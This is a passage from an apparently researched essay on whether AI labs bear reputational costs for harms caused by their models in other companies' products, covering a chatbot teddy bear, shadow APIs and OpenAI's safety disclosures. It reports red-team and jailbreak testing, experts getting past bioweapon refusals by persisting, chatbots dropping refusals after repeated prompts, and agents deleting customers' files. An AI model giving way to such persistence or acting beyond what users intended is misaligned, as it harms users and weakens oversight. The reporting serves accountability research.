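| A coding agent writes faulty software | The business that bought it | Yes, directly or through a cloud company |
| A lab hides a serious risk from its shareholders | The shareholders | Yes |
| A shop's chatbot gets the returns policy wrong | The shopper, and then the shop | Often not |
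| A fraudster uses a model to deceive a pensioner | The pensioner | No |
| Hackers use a model to attack a hospital | The hospital and its patients | Only if the hospital is also a customer |
| A model helps someone start a pandemic | The public, including the lab's customers and staff | Mostly not |

Leaked files and faulty code most resemble the cases in which companies lost the most. A lab has a strong commercial reason to prevent them, at least when the buyer can tell that the lab was at fault. Fraud and cyberattacks are more like pollution, since they injure people who aren't the lab's customers. The commercial reason to prevent them is even weaker than with pollution, because the person misusing the model may be a paying customer who got what he wanted.

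A catastrophe doesn't fit either category neatly. Most victims of a pandemic would be third parties, but the lab's customers would fall ill too, so they wouldn't ignore it. However, their reaction would come after the harm. Many smaller incidents might give the lab a warning first, but if those incidents hurt only third parties, the lab may not lose enough business to change what it does.

The polluters were publicly identified and still lost little beyond their legal penalties, so anonymity would have saved them little. Hiding the lab's name may therefore matter less when a model harms strangers than when it harms someone like the shopper with the boots, who could take her business elsewhere if she were using the lab's own app.

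### How far the results apply to labs

These studies cannot show how much a lab is protected when people don't know its model is involved, because the researchers always knew which company to examine. Armour and colleagues did include subsidiaries with their own names, such as HSBC's HFC Bank. HFC's customers may not have known that HSBC owned it, but investors could look that up. Investors have no comparable record of which lab's model runs in a shop's chatbot.

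The studies also cover only publicly traded companies. A private lab could still lose customers or struggle to raise money, but researchers would have no daily share price to measure the damage with. In the British cases, larger companies generally lost a smaller percentage of their value, so a scandal at Google might barely affect its parent company's share price even if it did real damage to the AI business.

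A fall in the share price doesn't guarantee better behaviour afterwards. Akey and colleagues found that companies' charitable foundations gave roughly $700,000 to $1.5 million more a year after a data breach, and that political contributions rose as well. Donations don't protect anyone's records, but companies also discussed computer security more often in their annual reports, which may reflect real improvements. The increase in donations came from companies that sold mainly to consumers, while those that sold mainly to other businesses gave little or nothing extra. A lab that sells mostly to businesses may likewise feel less need to win back the public.

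AI labs depend on engineers, who might care more about strangers than customers such as steel buyers do. Having to give something up discourages customers from joining a boycott, but it may not stop an engineer with several job offers, who can leave a lab without losing much. In other industries, though, Akey and colleagues found that companies raised wages after breaches of employees' records but not after breaches of customers' records, and found no clear rise after a wider set of scandals. If many employees had wanted extra pay to stay at a disgraced company, wages should have risen. AI engineers may be different, particularly those who joined a lab because of its promises about safety.

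Regulators can fine a company for harming people who aren't its customers, even when its customers don't care. Armour and colleagues argue in VoxEU's *Regulatory sanctions and reputational damage in financial markets* that fines should be much greater in such cases. Investors may react before any fine. If hackers used a lab's model to shut down a hospital, shareholders might sell because they expected strict new rules, even if every business customer stayed. In an event study, the resulting fall in share price would count as reputational loss because there would be no fine to subtract, but the pressure on the lab would come from the prospect of regulation.

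## Whether harm can be traced to the lab that made the model

In the share-price studies, everyone knew which company had broken the rules. But someone who gets a harmful answer from a chatbot under another company's brand has to find out which lab made the model, and whether the fault lay with the model itself or with something an intermediary had added.

### Why the cause of an answer is hard to see

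The accountability horizon that Cobbe and colleagues describe affects companies at both ends of the chain. The shoe shop can see the conversation and the lab knows how it trained the model, but neither has the other's information. Reed and colleagues suspect that companies mostly keep what they know about risks to themselves to protect commercial confidentiality. More openness would help only up to a point, because a company may not realise that it has created a risk, and some risks appear only when different companies' technologies are combined. The lab and the software supplier could each test their own product thoroughly and still miss such a risk. The map by Cen and colleagues can show that two organisations are connected, but not which of them caused a bad answer.

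The hidden instructions that each company gives the model can make harm hard to trace. *Position is Power* gives an example in which a lab tells its model to be a helpful assistant, a recipe company adds that it should suggest healthy meals, and a user asks what to cook. If the reply recommended a dangerous crash diet, the user would see only her own question and the answer. Asking the chatbot about its instructions might not help, because the ones Microsoft suggests for businesses that use OpenAI's models on its cloud tell the model not to reveal its rules.

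Hidden instructions can also change answers in ways that nobody intended. In experiments for *Position is Power*, researchers asked six commercial models to describe demographic groups. They also told each model something about its audience, for instance that the reader was a Christian, either in the hidden instructions or in the user's message. All six models wrote more biased descriptions when the information was in the hidden instructions, and the difference was greater in larger models. A user who complained about such a description might find that the same question got a harmless reply in the lab's own app. The lab could then blame the intermediary, which may only have mentioned who its readers were.

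A company that can read the instructions can check whether they caused a bad answer by sending them, with the same question, to a competing lab's model several times, because replies vary. If both models keep giving the bad answer, the instructions are the more likely cause. The software supplier could do this in an afternoon, but the shopper with the boots couldn't, because shoppers can't see the instructions.

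### The teddy bear that named its model

The best-documented case of a watchdog tracing harmful answers to a lab involves Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) covers four toys with built-in chatbots, including Kumma, that the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought for its annual toy safety tests. One of the four could not stay online long enough to test. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but its owner could choose a different model on a web page.

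PIRG's researchers asked the toys about dangerous household objects, drugs, sex and violence, first in short exchanges and then in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. Running on GPT-4o, Kumma told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. For knives, it suggested a kitchen drawer or a knife block, and also advised the child to ask an adult. In the longer conversations, it explained sexual fetishes in detail and brought up some of the subjects itself. When the researchers switched it to Mistral Large, a model from the French lab Mistral, the bear gave step-by-step instructions for lighting a match.

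PIRG published its report on November 13, 2025. Within days OpenAI suspended FoloToy for violating its policies and confirmed the suspension to PIRG in an email that Futurism quoted. FoloToy first planned to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its products and promised a safety audit of the whole range.

Accounts of what happened next conflict. FoloToy resumed sales before the end of November, after what it described as a full week of review. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reported that the web page for choosing Kumma's model now offered two versions of GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had released that month. On that basis, the headline said OpenAI had lifted the suspension, but the article itself was more cautious, and neither company had answered Landymore's questions. In December, Landymore's *Another AI-Powered Children’s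 Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* stated as fact that Kumma was running OpenAI's latest models.

OpenAI later contradicted this. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that when PIRG contacted OpenAI for a follow-up report in March 2026, the company replied that FoloToy's access was still revoked. FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 at the time. PIRG established that the bear ran on GPT-4o during most of its tests, and OpenAI confirms that it suspended FoloToy in November, but nobody outside FoloToy seems to know which model the bear used between then and March.

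FoloToy may have been advertising a model it no longer had. Or it may have opened a new account under a different name, which would have been easy, or used one of the models whose weights OpenAI publishes, though GPT-5.1 is not among them. Landymore raises these three possibilities without evidence for any of them. FoloToy could also have bought access from an intermediary, since suspending its account with the lab doesn't necessarily stop somebody else from selling it the same model.

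Harding (2025) reports in *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* that the Kumma bear no longer explained fetishes or how to light a match when PIRG retested it in December. FoloToy had told PIRG that it used its own content filters instead of OpenAI's, so the improvement could have come from better filters, a different model or both. This makes it hard to tell which company made the toy safer, just as it was hard to tell which was responsible for its earlier unsafe answers.

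Journalists mixed up the models, even though PIRG had printed the model's name next to the most serious answers. As a result, OpenAI took some of the blame for Mistral's model while escaping some for its own. Landymore's November article attributed the advice about knives and pills to Mistral's model, but PIRG had got it from GPT-4o. Harding described Kumma as a toy that ran on GPT-4o mini and gave instructions for lighting a match, though in PIRG's November report those instructions came from Mistral's model. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025) mentioned the match instructions when explaining why OpenAI had suspended FoloToy, so a reader could easily blame OpenAI for them too.

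Still, OpenAI felt pressure over a product that carried another company's name, because PIRG, a watchdog group, bought the toy and spent hours talking to it, and because FoloToy told customers which model it used. OpenAI says that it monitors how businesses use its models and runs software to detect harm to minors, but it suspended FoloToy only after PIRG had published. FoloToy was probably a tiny customer. Mattel, which makes Barbie, was a much more valuable partner, and OpenAI had announced a deal with it that June. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI acted quickly to reassure companies like Mattel or was just enforcing its rules once somebody pointed out a violation.

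### Toys whose models nobody could confirm

Most of the other toys would have been harder to trace to a lab. Curio makes a talking rocket called Grok, which is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. Its fine print lists OpenAI and Perplexity among the companies that may receive a child's data, but Murray and colleagues could not tell which models the toy used. The makers of Miko 3, a robot sold at Walmart and Target, named no model on the product page or the box. If either toy had behaved as badly as Kumma, PIRG could have named the toymaker but would have had to guess which lab made the model.

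A toymaker can also name the model it uses without making the toy easier to trace. In December 2025 PIRG reported that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, a toy for children aged three and up, had discussed bondage with PIRG's researchers. This took about 20 minutes of conversation, compared with ten for Kumma. Alilo, a Chinese company, advertised the bunny as running on GPT-4o mini. But OpenAI told Harding that it had no direct relationship with Alilo and had seen no API activity from Alilo's domain. It said it was investigating.

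OpenAI's reply doesn't rule out that Alilo used its model. Alilo could have reached GPT-4o mini through a supplier that sent requests under a different name, much as the shoe shop reaches its model through a software company and a cloud marketplace. The advertisement could also have been false. OpenAI would deserve some of the criticism only if Alilo had used its model, but a parent reading the news could not tell whether it had.

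A year later the bunny was still giving explicit answers. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes PIRG's tests of seven AI toys for its 2026 report. The bunny and a $120 stuffed panda from GoLabs talked about sex and told researchers where to find dangerous items, and their safety filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

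The contrast with Kumma fits the idea that attribution matters. OpenAI could close FoloToy's account but could find no account for Alilo. But two toys are too few to prove much, and their makers also behaved differently. FoloToy withdrew and changed its products, while Alilo did not answer Harding's questions. If Alilo cared less about criticism in the American press, it might have left the bunny unchanged even if OpenAI had found and suspended an account.

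Shops can stop selling a toy because of what it says to children without knowing which lab made its model. Mortimer (2026) reports in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that the British government, Amazon and eBay were looking into a bunny for toddlers that had given sexualised responses. Removing such a toy from sale may protect British toddlers, but it puts no pressure on the lab, which could go on supplying the same model to other toymakers.

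PIRG's March 2026 report suggests that false or careless claims about models are fairly common. According to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens* (2026), PIRG found more than 20 toys online that claimed to use OpenAI's models and five that claimed to use Google's. Some misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' systems. Toymakers have an incentive to advertise a famous model whether or not they pay to use it.

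The labs could check these claims more easily if they asked customers what they were building. PIRG's researchers signed up as business customers and found that Google, OpenAI and xAI did not substantively vet whether the researchers planned a product for children, though Anthropic did ask. They used three labs' platforms to build chatbots that imitated an AI teddy bear, each in less than 15 minutes. R.J. Cross, who led the work, told Landymore that a lab should at least want a list of everyone who says they plan to make a children's product. Such a list would not catch a toymaker that lied or bought through an intermediary. But without one, a lab that sees its name on a toy has to begin its check with the toymaker's internet domain, as OpenAI apparently did with Alilo.

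### When the label names the wrong model

Shadow APIs make false labels a more systematic problem. These services are popular where a lab's official API is expensive or unavailable, as OpenAI's is in China, Russia and Iran. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 17 of them by searching code published with academic papers. The services appeared in 187 papers, so their customers included AI researchers, who should be harder to fool than a shopper or a parent. Individuals with no clear public identity ran 15 of the 17.

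Zhang and colleagues audited three popular services more closely. They requested eight models from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese lab DeepSeek on each service, which gave them 24 combinations. They put the same questions to the shadow service and to the lab's official API, with the same settings, and averaged three runs. They tested all eight models on maths and science, and one model from each lab on medicine and law as well.

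In a safety test, the researchers checked whether the same three models would comply with disguised harmful requests, such as ones that were encoded or had the characters in a sentence reversed. Another AI model scored the replies, giving higher scores to more harmful ones. The table shows some of the largest differences.

| Test | Model the customer requested | Official API | Shadow APIs |
|---|---|---|---|
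| Medical exam questions, share correct | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.82% | About 37% on all three |
| Harmfulness, reversed text | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.90 | About 0.67 on all three |
| Harmfulness, encoded text, first set of requests | GPT-5 mini | 0.02 | 0.04 on one service |
| Harmfulness, encoded text, second set of requests | GPT-5 mini | 0.01 | 0.05 on the same service |

One medical question described a woman in labour, bleeding heavily, who asks to leave a hospital that isn't equipped for high-risk pregnancies. In all three runs, Google's official service chose the correct answer, which was to treat her and transfer her after a written request. All three shadow services got it wrong every time. Results on other tests varied more. On maths and science, one shadow service averaged 2.64 percentage points below the official APIs, while another scored 40 points lower on competition maths when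 asked for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The shadow services were unpredictable on safety but not generally worse. The fivefold increase for GPT-5 mini is small in absolute terms because it starts from almost nothing. The drop for Gemini 2.5 Flash is much larger and makes the shadow services look safer than Google. This may be because a weaker model can't make sense of reversed text, so it fails to answer harmful requests that a better model would have understood. Zhang and colleagues did not establish the cause. But a researcher who tested Gemini through one of these services could report that it was safer than it really is, giving Google undeserved credit.

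Zhang and colleagues used a fingerprinting tool to find out which models were really answering. The tool sends chosen questions and compares the replies with those of known models. It was right 96% of the time in a trial on services whose models the researchers had set up themselves. In 11 of the 24 combinations, the replies did not match the advertised model, and in three more the match was poor.

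Only four of the 11 matched another company's model, which matters for who gets blamed. Two services that sold access to GPT-5 gave replies resembling GLM-4's, a much smaller Chinese model whose weights are public. One request for GPT-4o mini seemed to go to Alibaba's Qwen, and one for a DeepSeek model to Google's Gemma. The other seven matched a different model or version from the right lab, and in four of those the customer seems to have received a larger or newer model than the one requested. Dishonest sellers would have little reason to do that, so some of these may be errors by the tool or careless routing.

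The worst medical results are also hard to explain. The tool identified the model on all three shadow services as Gemini 2.5 Flash, even though they answered fewer than half as many medical questions correctly as Google did. Either the tool missed a switch to another model or something else was wrong with the services. The effect on a customer is much the same in both cases, because the bad answers came under Google's name.

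A customer who pays for GPT-5 but gets GLM-4 will probably blame OpenAI for GLM-4's mistakes. Zhang and colleagues argue that shadow APIs damage the labs' reputations in this way, though they did not measure the damage. If fakes became common enough, a lab's name would work like the group reputations in Tirole's model. OpenAI could make GPT-5 safer and still have its reputation suffer because of models it didn't train. It would then have reason to spend money on shutting down the fakes, which would protect its name, and perhaps its customers, but would not make its own models safer.

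### Whether outsiders could identify a hidden model

The same fingerprinting could help watchdogs identify the model in a white-label product. If PIRG had been able to confirm that the Alilo bunny used GPT-4o mini, OpenAI would have found it harder to distance itself from the toy. A toy is harder to test than an API, though, because it takes spoken questions and the toymaker's filters and instructions may block or alter the replies. The result would also be a probability, which might be enough for a journalist, but a court might still want the supplier's records.

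Another limitation is that a service that passes the test one week may use a different model the next, as Zhang and colleagues point out. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot gives the shopper bad advice in March, and a researcher fingerprints it in June. By then the supplier may have switched to another lab's model, and the researcher would name the wrong lab with some confidence. The supplier could prevent this by publishing a record of which model wrote each answer, but it has little reason to do so.

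The pensioner who loses her savings to a fraudster has even less to go on. She has his messages, but no chatbot that anyone can question. Researchers have identified which model produced a piece of text from its style, but a few short messages that the fraudster may have edited are a poor sample, and he won't say which model he used. Unless the lab or an intermediary finds the conversation in its own records, the lab will probably never be connected to the fraud.

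An investigator could identify the lab behind a fine-tuned model and still not know who was at fault. If Cursor's Composer 2.5 wrote dangerous code, the investigator might use a fingerprint to trace it to Moonshot's Kimi model. They would still have to give the same task to the original Kimi K2.5 to see whether the fault was there before Cursor's training.

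## Whether safeguards are weaker outside the labs' own apps

A lab that expects little blame for what its models do in other companies' products has a financial reason to test those models less, publish less about them and spend less on monitoring. OpenAI seemed to do this in spring 2025, when it released a new model to businesses without its usual safety report.

### GPT-4.1's missing system card

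OpenAI began selling GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions, mini and nano, on April 14, 2025. Businesses could use all three through the API, but Willison (2025), in *GPT-4.1*, noted that day that they were not available in ChatGPT. OpenAI usually publishes a system card, a report on safety tests and known risks, with a new model, but it published none for GPT-4.1. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to an excerpt on the news site AllSides.

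CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing* gives OpenAI's reasoning in more detail. OpenAI's newly revised safety framework focuses on severe harms and on releases that could plausibly reach a new level of dangerous capability. The company also pointed to a 2023 statement that it would prioritise safety testing for models more powerful than the rest of the industry's. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, accepted that people could disagree about whether models like GPT-4.1 need such testing, but he wanted the company to be clearer that it had backed away from an earlier commitment.

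Some API customers noticed the omission at once. One of them, Reece (2025), called it "a little concerning" the next day. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, set up a financial-advice chatbot with 11 security rules, covering problems such as leaked data and harmful content. It then put the chatbot through more than 1,000 simulated cases. With the same instructions, GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as the older GPT-4o to go off topic or allow deliberate misuse. The failure rate could still be low, and SplxAI's business depends on companies worrying about such faults. But a software supplier would want this information before switching models.

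OpenAI had warned customers that GPT-4.1 needed more explicit instructions. SplxAI found that adding OpenAI's recommended wording to its old instructions didn't help, and sometimes raised the error rate. Writing instructions from scratch worked better, but took SplxAI's specialists four to five hours. CyberScoop points out that a less technical business would probably reuse its old instructions. If the shoe shop's supplier had done that, the shop's chatbot could have become easier to misuse without anyone at the shop changing anything.

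The missing report doesn't seem to have put many people off. A month later OpenAI added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT because users had asked for it, although it had planned to keep the model on the API. According to VentureBeat, paying subscribers got the full version first, and the mini version replaced GPT-4o mini for everyone. OpenAI also opened a website called the Safety Evaluations Hub, which Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* dates to May 14, 2025. The Hub gave these scores for GPT-4.1, on a scale where 1 is best:

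| What OpenAI tested | GPT-4.1's score |
|---|---|
| Safe replies to standard harmful requests | 0.99 |
| Safe replies to harder requests | 0.86 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training) written by people | 0.96 |
| Resistance to jailbreaks from an academic test, StrongReject | 0.23 |
| Following system instructions when a user's message conflicts with them | 0.71 |

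The last score matters most to an intermediary. If a shop's instructions forbid refunds after 30 days and a customer insists on a late refund, the shop needs the model to follow its instructions. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, meaning it handled about seven in ten of OpenAI's test conflicts correctly. On StrongReject, it did worse than GPT-4o mini and o3, a more capable OpenAI model. Businesses had been building products on GPT-4.1 for a month before the Hub opened.

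OpenAI published the scores shortly before GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, but it probably didn't build the Hub for that launch, because the Hub also covered other models, including GPT-4.5. OpenAI described the Hub's contents as only a subset of its safety results. Although GPT-4.1 was by then a visible product under OpenAI's own name, its users still got selected scores instead of a system card. If OpenAI had omitted the system card only because the model got little public attention, it should have published a full report in May.

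### Whether the model was too weak to need one

OpenAI's explanation has some support. Two days after GPT-4.1, it released two more capable models, o3 and o4-mini, with a full system card. According to the card, OpenAI's safety advisory group found that neither model had reached the "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks or AI self-improvement. GPT-4.1 therefore probably had not reached it either, and a report on its catastrophic risks might have added little.

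OpenAI had published a safety report on a model with modest capabilities before, though. Its *GPT-4.5 System Card* describes extensive safety tests of a model released that February, which found no significant increase in risk over existing models. GPT-4.1 then scored higher than GPT-4.5 on coding. OpenAI may have expected more surprises from GPT-4.5 because it was much larger and more expensive, but it clearly did not consider the lack of added risk enough by itself to skip the report.

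A chatbot also doesn't need frontier abilities to leak a customer's records or give bad financial advice. Dominik Jurinčić, who worked on SplxAI's tests, told CyberScoop that OpenAI had marketed GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, its most popular model among businesses, and that he expected many businesses to upgrade. For their users, the relevant comparison was between GPT-4.1 and the GPT-4o they already had, and GPT-4.1 did worse on SplxAI's tests.

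OpenAI was also late with the system card for deep research, a highly visible ChatGPT feature that searches the web and writes long reports. The feature launched in February 2025, weeks before its card appeared. OpenAI was under competitive pressure to release products quickly, which explains the delay better than a lack of public attention does. The same pressure could partly explain what happened with GPT-4.1.

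GPT-4.1's limited abilities probably explain the missing analysis of catastrophic risk, which makes the case weaker evidence of neglect. But OpenAI also didn't publish ordinary safety scores on the day it started selling the model, and the model's limits don't explain that. Selling it only to businesses may have made it easier for OpenAI to avoid consequences for that omission.

### API-only releases since GPT-4.1

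OpenAI did publish system cards for the later API-only releases below, which suggests that it didn't routinely disclose less about models the public couldn't use directly.

| Release | Where it was available at launch | What OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| Deep research, February 2025 | ChatGPT | System card weeks later |
| GPT-4.1, April 2025 | API only | No system card; selected scores a month later |
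| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | ChatGPT and API | System card |
| GPT-5 nano, August 2025 | API only | Covered in the GPT-5 system card |
| GPT-5.4 nano, March 2026 | API only | Addendum to a system card |
| GPT-5.6 preview, June 2026 | API and Codex, for approved partners | System card |

GPT-5 nano is a useful comparison because OpenAI's GPT-5 card lists it as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano. The card focuses on the larger models and puts the evaluations of the others in an appendix. An appendix is less prominent than a separate report, but it is more than GPT-4.1 nano got at its launch.

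The closest 2026 match to GPT-4.1 is GPT-5.4 nano, released on March 17 (Willison 2026, *GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano*). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4 mini and nano* describes it as the smallest and cheapest version of GPT-5.4, for jobs such as sorting and extracting data. It scored 39% on a test of operating a computer, compared with 75% for the full GPT-5.4. OpenAI could have called nano "not a frontier model" with more justification than in 2025, but it directed readers to a system card addendum. However, it released mini in ChatGPT the same day and might have written the addendum for that model alone.

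*GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that when the GPT-5.6 preview began, only organisations approved by the US government could use it, through the API and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI still published its *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) with the preview on June 26. But these were OpenAI's new flagship models, the government was watching closely, and OpenAI planned to offer them to everyone within weeks. Those were good reasons to publish a card, and they had nothing to do with how OpenAI treats obscure products.

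By late 2026 OpenAI was also documenting small changes. Its *Deployment safety* page lists addenda for an October update to GPT-6 Luna and for GPT-6.1 Terra, and a separate card for GPT-6 Cyber. The complaints about GPT-4.1 may have contributed to this. If so, reputational pressure worked on an API-only model because journalists, researchers and paying customers noticed, even though the general public didn't. New rules or an easier way to produce these reports could also have had this effect.

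A system card can still be more informative about ChatGPT than about the shoe shop's chatbot. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) uses typical ChatGPT prompts to estimate how often the model would deceive people, and it measures factual errors on ChatGPT conversations that users had flagged. This is a sensible use of the data OpenAI has, but a debt collector's chatbot holds conversations that rarely occur in ChatGPT, so the tests could miss a fault that the chatbot's users meet every day.

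### Protections the customer has to supply

Much of what protects a ChatGPT user is outside the model. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) warn in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that many of these protections may be missing when another company uses the model through the API, where safety becomes that company's responsibility. Labs advise customers on adding protections, and other firms sell tools that provide them. But Strauss and colleagues found little or no published research on how many customers add protections or how well those protections work.

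This conclusion comes from a review of 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as medical and financial uses, persuasion and misinformation. Hardly anyone has studied whether API customers neglect safety, so the absence of evidence that they do is not very reassuring.

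The table shows who can provide each protection. The entries on monitoring and watermarks come from OpenAI's documents, and the rest follow from who controls the account, the instructions and the screen.

| Protection | In the lab's own app | In another company's product |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals trained into the model | Present | Present, unless fine-tuning has weakened them |
| Standing instructions to the model | The lab writes them | The intermediary writes most of them |
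| Age checks | The lab can check its account holders | The intermediary has to do it |
| Help for someone in crisis | Trained replies, plus whatever the lab adds to the screen | Trained replies, plus whatever the intermediary adds |
| Monitoring for misuse | The lab can act against one person's account | The lab sees the intermediary's account, and individual users only if the intermediary identifies them |
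| Keeping conversations for investigators | The lab decides, within its privacy policy | Depends on the lab's agreement with the intermediary |
| Watermarks on OpenAI's images | Present | Present if the image comes from OpenAI's API |

Age checks are especially hard for a lab to provide when another company runs the product. In its own app, a lab can ask users their age or look for signs that a user is a child. When a talking toy sends a question through the API, the lab sees only the toymaker's account, which belongs to an adult. The lab has to rely on the toymaker to say that children will use the product and to add suitable filters, as FoloToy said it had done with its teddy bear.

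Responsibility for crisis support is shared more evenly between the lab and the intermediary. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports that 95.9% of the model's replies to a set of deliberately difficult self-harm conversations complied with its policy. Since OpenAI trained this behaviour into the model, someone who confides in a shop's chatbot that runs on GPT-5.5 should benefit from it too. But only the shop or its chatbot supplier can put a helpline number beside the chat window or alert a member of staff. The supplier may also have told the model to discuss only orders and returns, without considering what would happen if a customer said she wanted to die.

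Training alone leaves gaps that matter when a product sends many replies. OpenAI estimated that, without other protections, about 0.056% of GPT-5.5's replies in ChatGPT-like conversations might break its harassment policy. At that rate, a white-label product that sent a million replies a month would produce about 560 such replies. OpenAI expects a lower rate in practice because it has other protections, but the white-label product may lack some of them.

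The same is true of much more dangerous requests. When OpenAI hired experts to try to get help with biological weapons from its model, they sometimes got past the model's training by persisting. A separate program that checks the conversation identified the serious cases, and OpenAI says the version it launched blocked them. A product that used the model without this program would have been less safe against the same experts, however well OpenAI had trained the model.

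OpenAI has also shifted some of its effort from testing the model to monitoring how people use it. CyberScoop reports that when OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, it dropped persuasion, which includes disinformation and attempts to influence elections, from the risks it tests for before release. The company said it would address these through research into influence campaigns and stricter licensing terms. Correcting a fault before release removes it from every product built on the model, but detecting problems after release depends on what OpenAI can see, and it sees least when another company handles the users.

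### Monitoring users the lab cannot see

OpenAI monitors API traffic. A day after it published the GPT-5.5 system card, it added a description of the API's safeguards, most of which concern hacking. One program picks out conversations about cybersecurity, and a second blocks replies that are too dangerous. If an account repeatedly triggers these checks, OpenAI may restrict or ban it. The thresholds vary by product.

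OpenAI lets API customers attach a safety identifier to each request, a code that distinguishes one end user from another. If a visitor to a coding website uses its chatbot to plan an attack, OpenAI can use the identifier to act against that visitor without closing the website's account. Closing the account would cut off its other users and lose OpenAI a customer. The card describes the identifier as something customers can add, so OpenAI's ability to single out an attacker depends partly on whether the website has set it up.

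OpenAI asks more of customers whose users do a lot of security work or coding. Some let OpenAI keep conversations that its software has flagged as a severe hacking risk, so that its staff can investigate. Others share information about threats instead. OpenAI had to negotiate this, which suggests that its investigators couldn't otherwise count on having those conversations. It left its existing arrangements in place for most customers, who have little to do with hacking. This is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the closest cooperation therefore covers hacking and not, say, the risks of a companionship app that lonely teenagers use.

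Anthropic's monitoring has also depended on how people reached Claude. For the 2024 elections, Anthropic said it changed Claude's instructions on its own website and audited how customers used its own API. For people who reached Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, it said it worked with those companies to detect and reduce harm. That wording implies less direct control, and the clouds now account for nearly half of Anthropic's revenue. Strauss and colleagues likewise noted in 2025 that Clio, Anthropic's privacy-preserving tool for studying conversations, covered users of Anthropic's app but not its business customers' users.

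Labs have extended some costly protections to every route, however. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI began monitoring for misaligned behaviour, meaning actions that the user or OpenAI didn't intend, whenever anyone outside the company used the model with tools. It said this took significant computing power. Misaligned agents can delete a paying customer's files, so monitoring has obvious commercial value. Commercial value is a weaker explanation for watermarks, because the person who buys an image gets little from them. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, the company decided to add invisible watermarks to images made in ChatGPT, in Codex or through the API. Adding a watermark costs little once the system exists, and the watermark stays with the image whichever company's product displays it.

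Weaker restrictions are sometimes deliberate. Security professionals need help with tasks that would seem alarming if a stranger asked about them, so OpenAI gives verified customers access to abilities that it blocks for everyone else. The organisations approved for the GPT-5.6 preview could also get versions with relaxed safeguards, which refused fewer requests, but OpenAI knew much more about who these users were. Comparing only refusal rates across channels would make this look like neglect.

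Protection outside the labs' own apps depends heavily on the type of harm. OpenAI has built ways to catch hackers who use other companies' products, since a large attack could bring in investigators and damage its most valuable relationships. It has left age checks and most of the response to a crisis to those companies. In such cases, the first news story would also name the other company rather than the lab.

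### Wrong answers about voting

A test before the 2026 American midterm elections led to a public argument over whether the API was less safe than the labs' own apps. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises a report on the test by the broadcaster NPR. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had commissioned the consultancy Dewey Square Group to put real voters' questions to seven chatbots and AI search tools. In October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline.

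The results depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones, so anyone who relied on them could have lost the chance to vote.

Anthropic responded that the researchers had done part of the work through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The researchers said they had separately compared Claude's API and web answers and found them similar.

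If the researchers are right, Claude's own website gave voters little more protection on these questions than the API did, and both were poor. That would fit the view that reputational pressure is too weak even where a lab's name is on the screen. If Anthropic is right, the result understates the protection on its website but still applies to products built on Claude. Its defence would then confirm that people who use Claude through another company can get worse answers, even about something as basic as an election date.

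Web search is one safeguard that could differ, because a company that builds a product on the API decides whether to give the model a search tool. Without one, the model has to rely on what it learned in training. When Anthropic tested its models for the midterms with more than 600 variations of questions about candidates, dates and voting procedures, Claude Opus 4.7 searched the web 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time. But searching doesn't guarantee a correct answer, and these may not be the models that answered the researchers in October.

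NPR also ran its own smaller test, asking five chatbots to help imaginary New York voters choose candidates. All five refused at first. After two or three prompts, some of which described the voter as being in a hurry, every chatbot except Gemini gave lists to the liberal and conservative voters. Anthropic said Claude's lists were responses to the criteria in the prompts. It also said it had recently changed the default instructions on Claude's website to improve answers to requests for voting advice, which made up about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September.

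That correction shows how a lab can respond to bad publicity without helping everyone who uses its model. Changing the instructions on a website is quick and inexpensive. But if a local newspaper offered its readers a chatbot built on Claude, the chatbot would follow the newspaper's own instructions, and readers would benefit only if the newspaper made a similar change.

Microsoft has long used OpenAI's models in Copilot, but it also uses other models, and Copilot has its own search system and instructions. The error rates aren't enough to tell which of these caused the gap between one wrong answer in four and one in ten, so the gap can't simply be attributed to using a lab's model through another company. Microsoft had to answer to NPR for Copilot's mistakes, and said it had improved the product. If an OpenAI model contributed to those mistakes, OpenAI took none of the blame.

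### When a customer retrains the model

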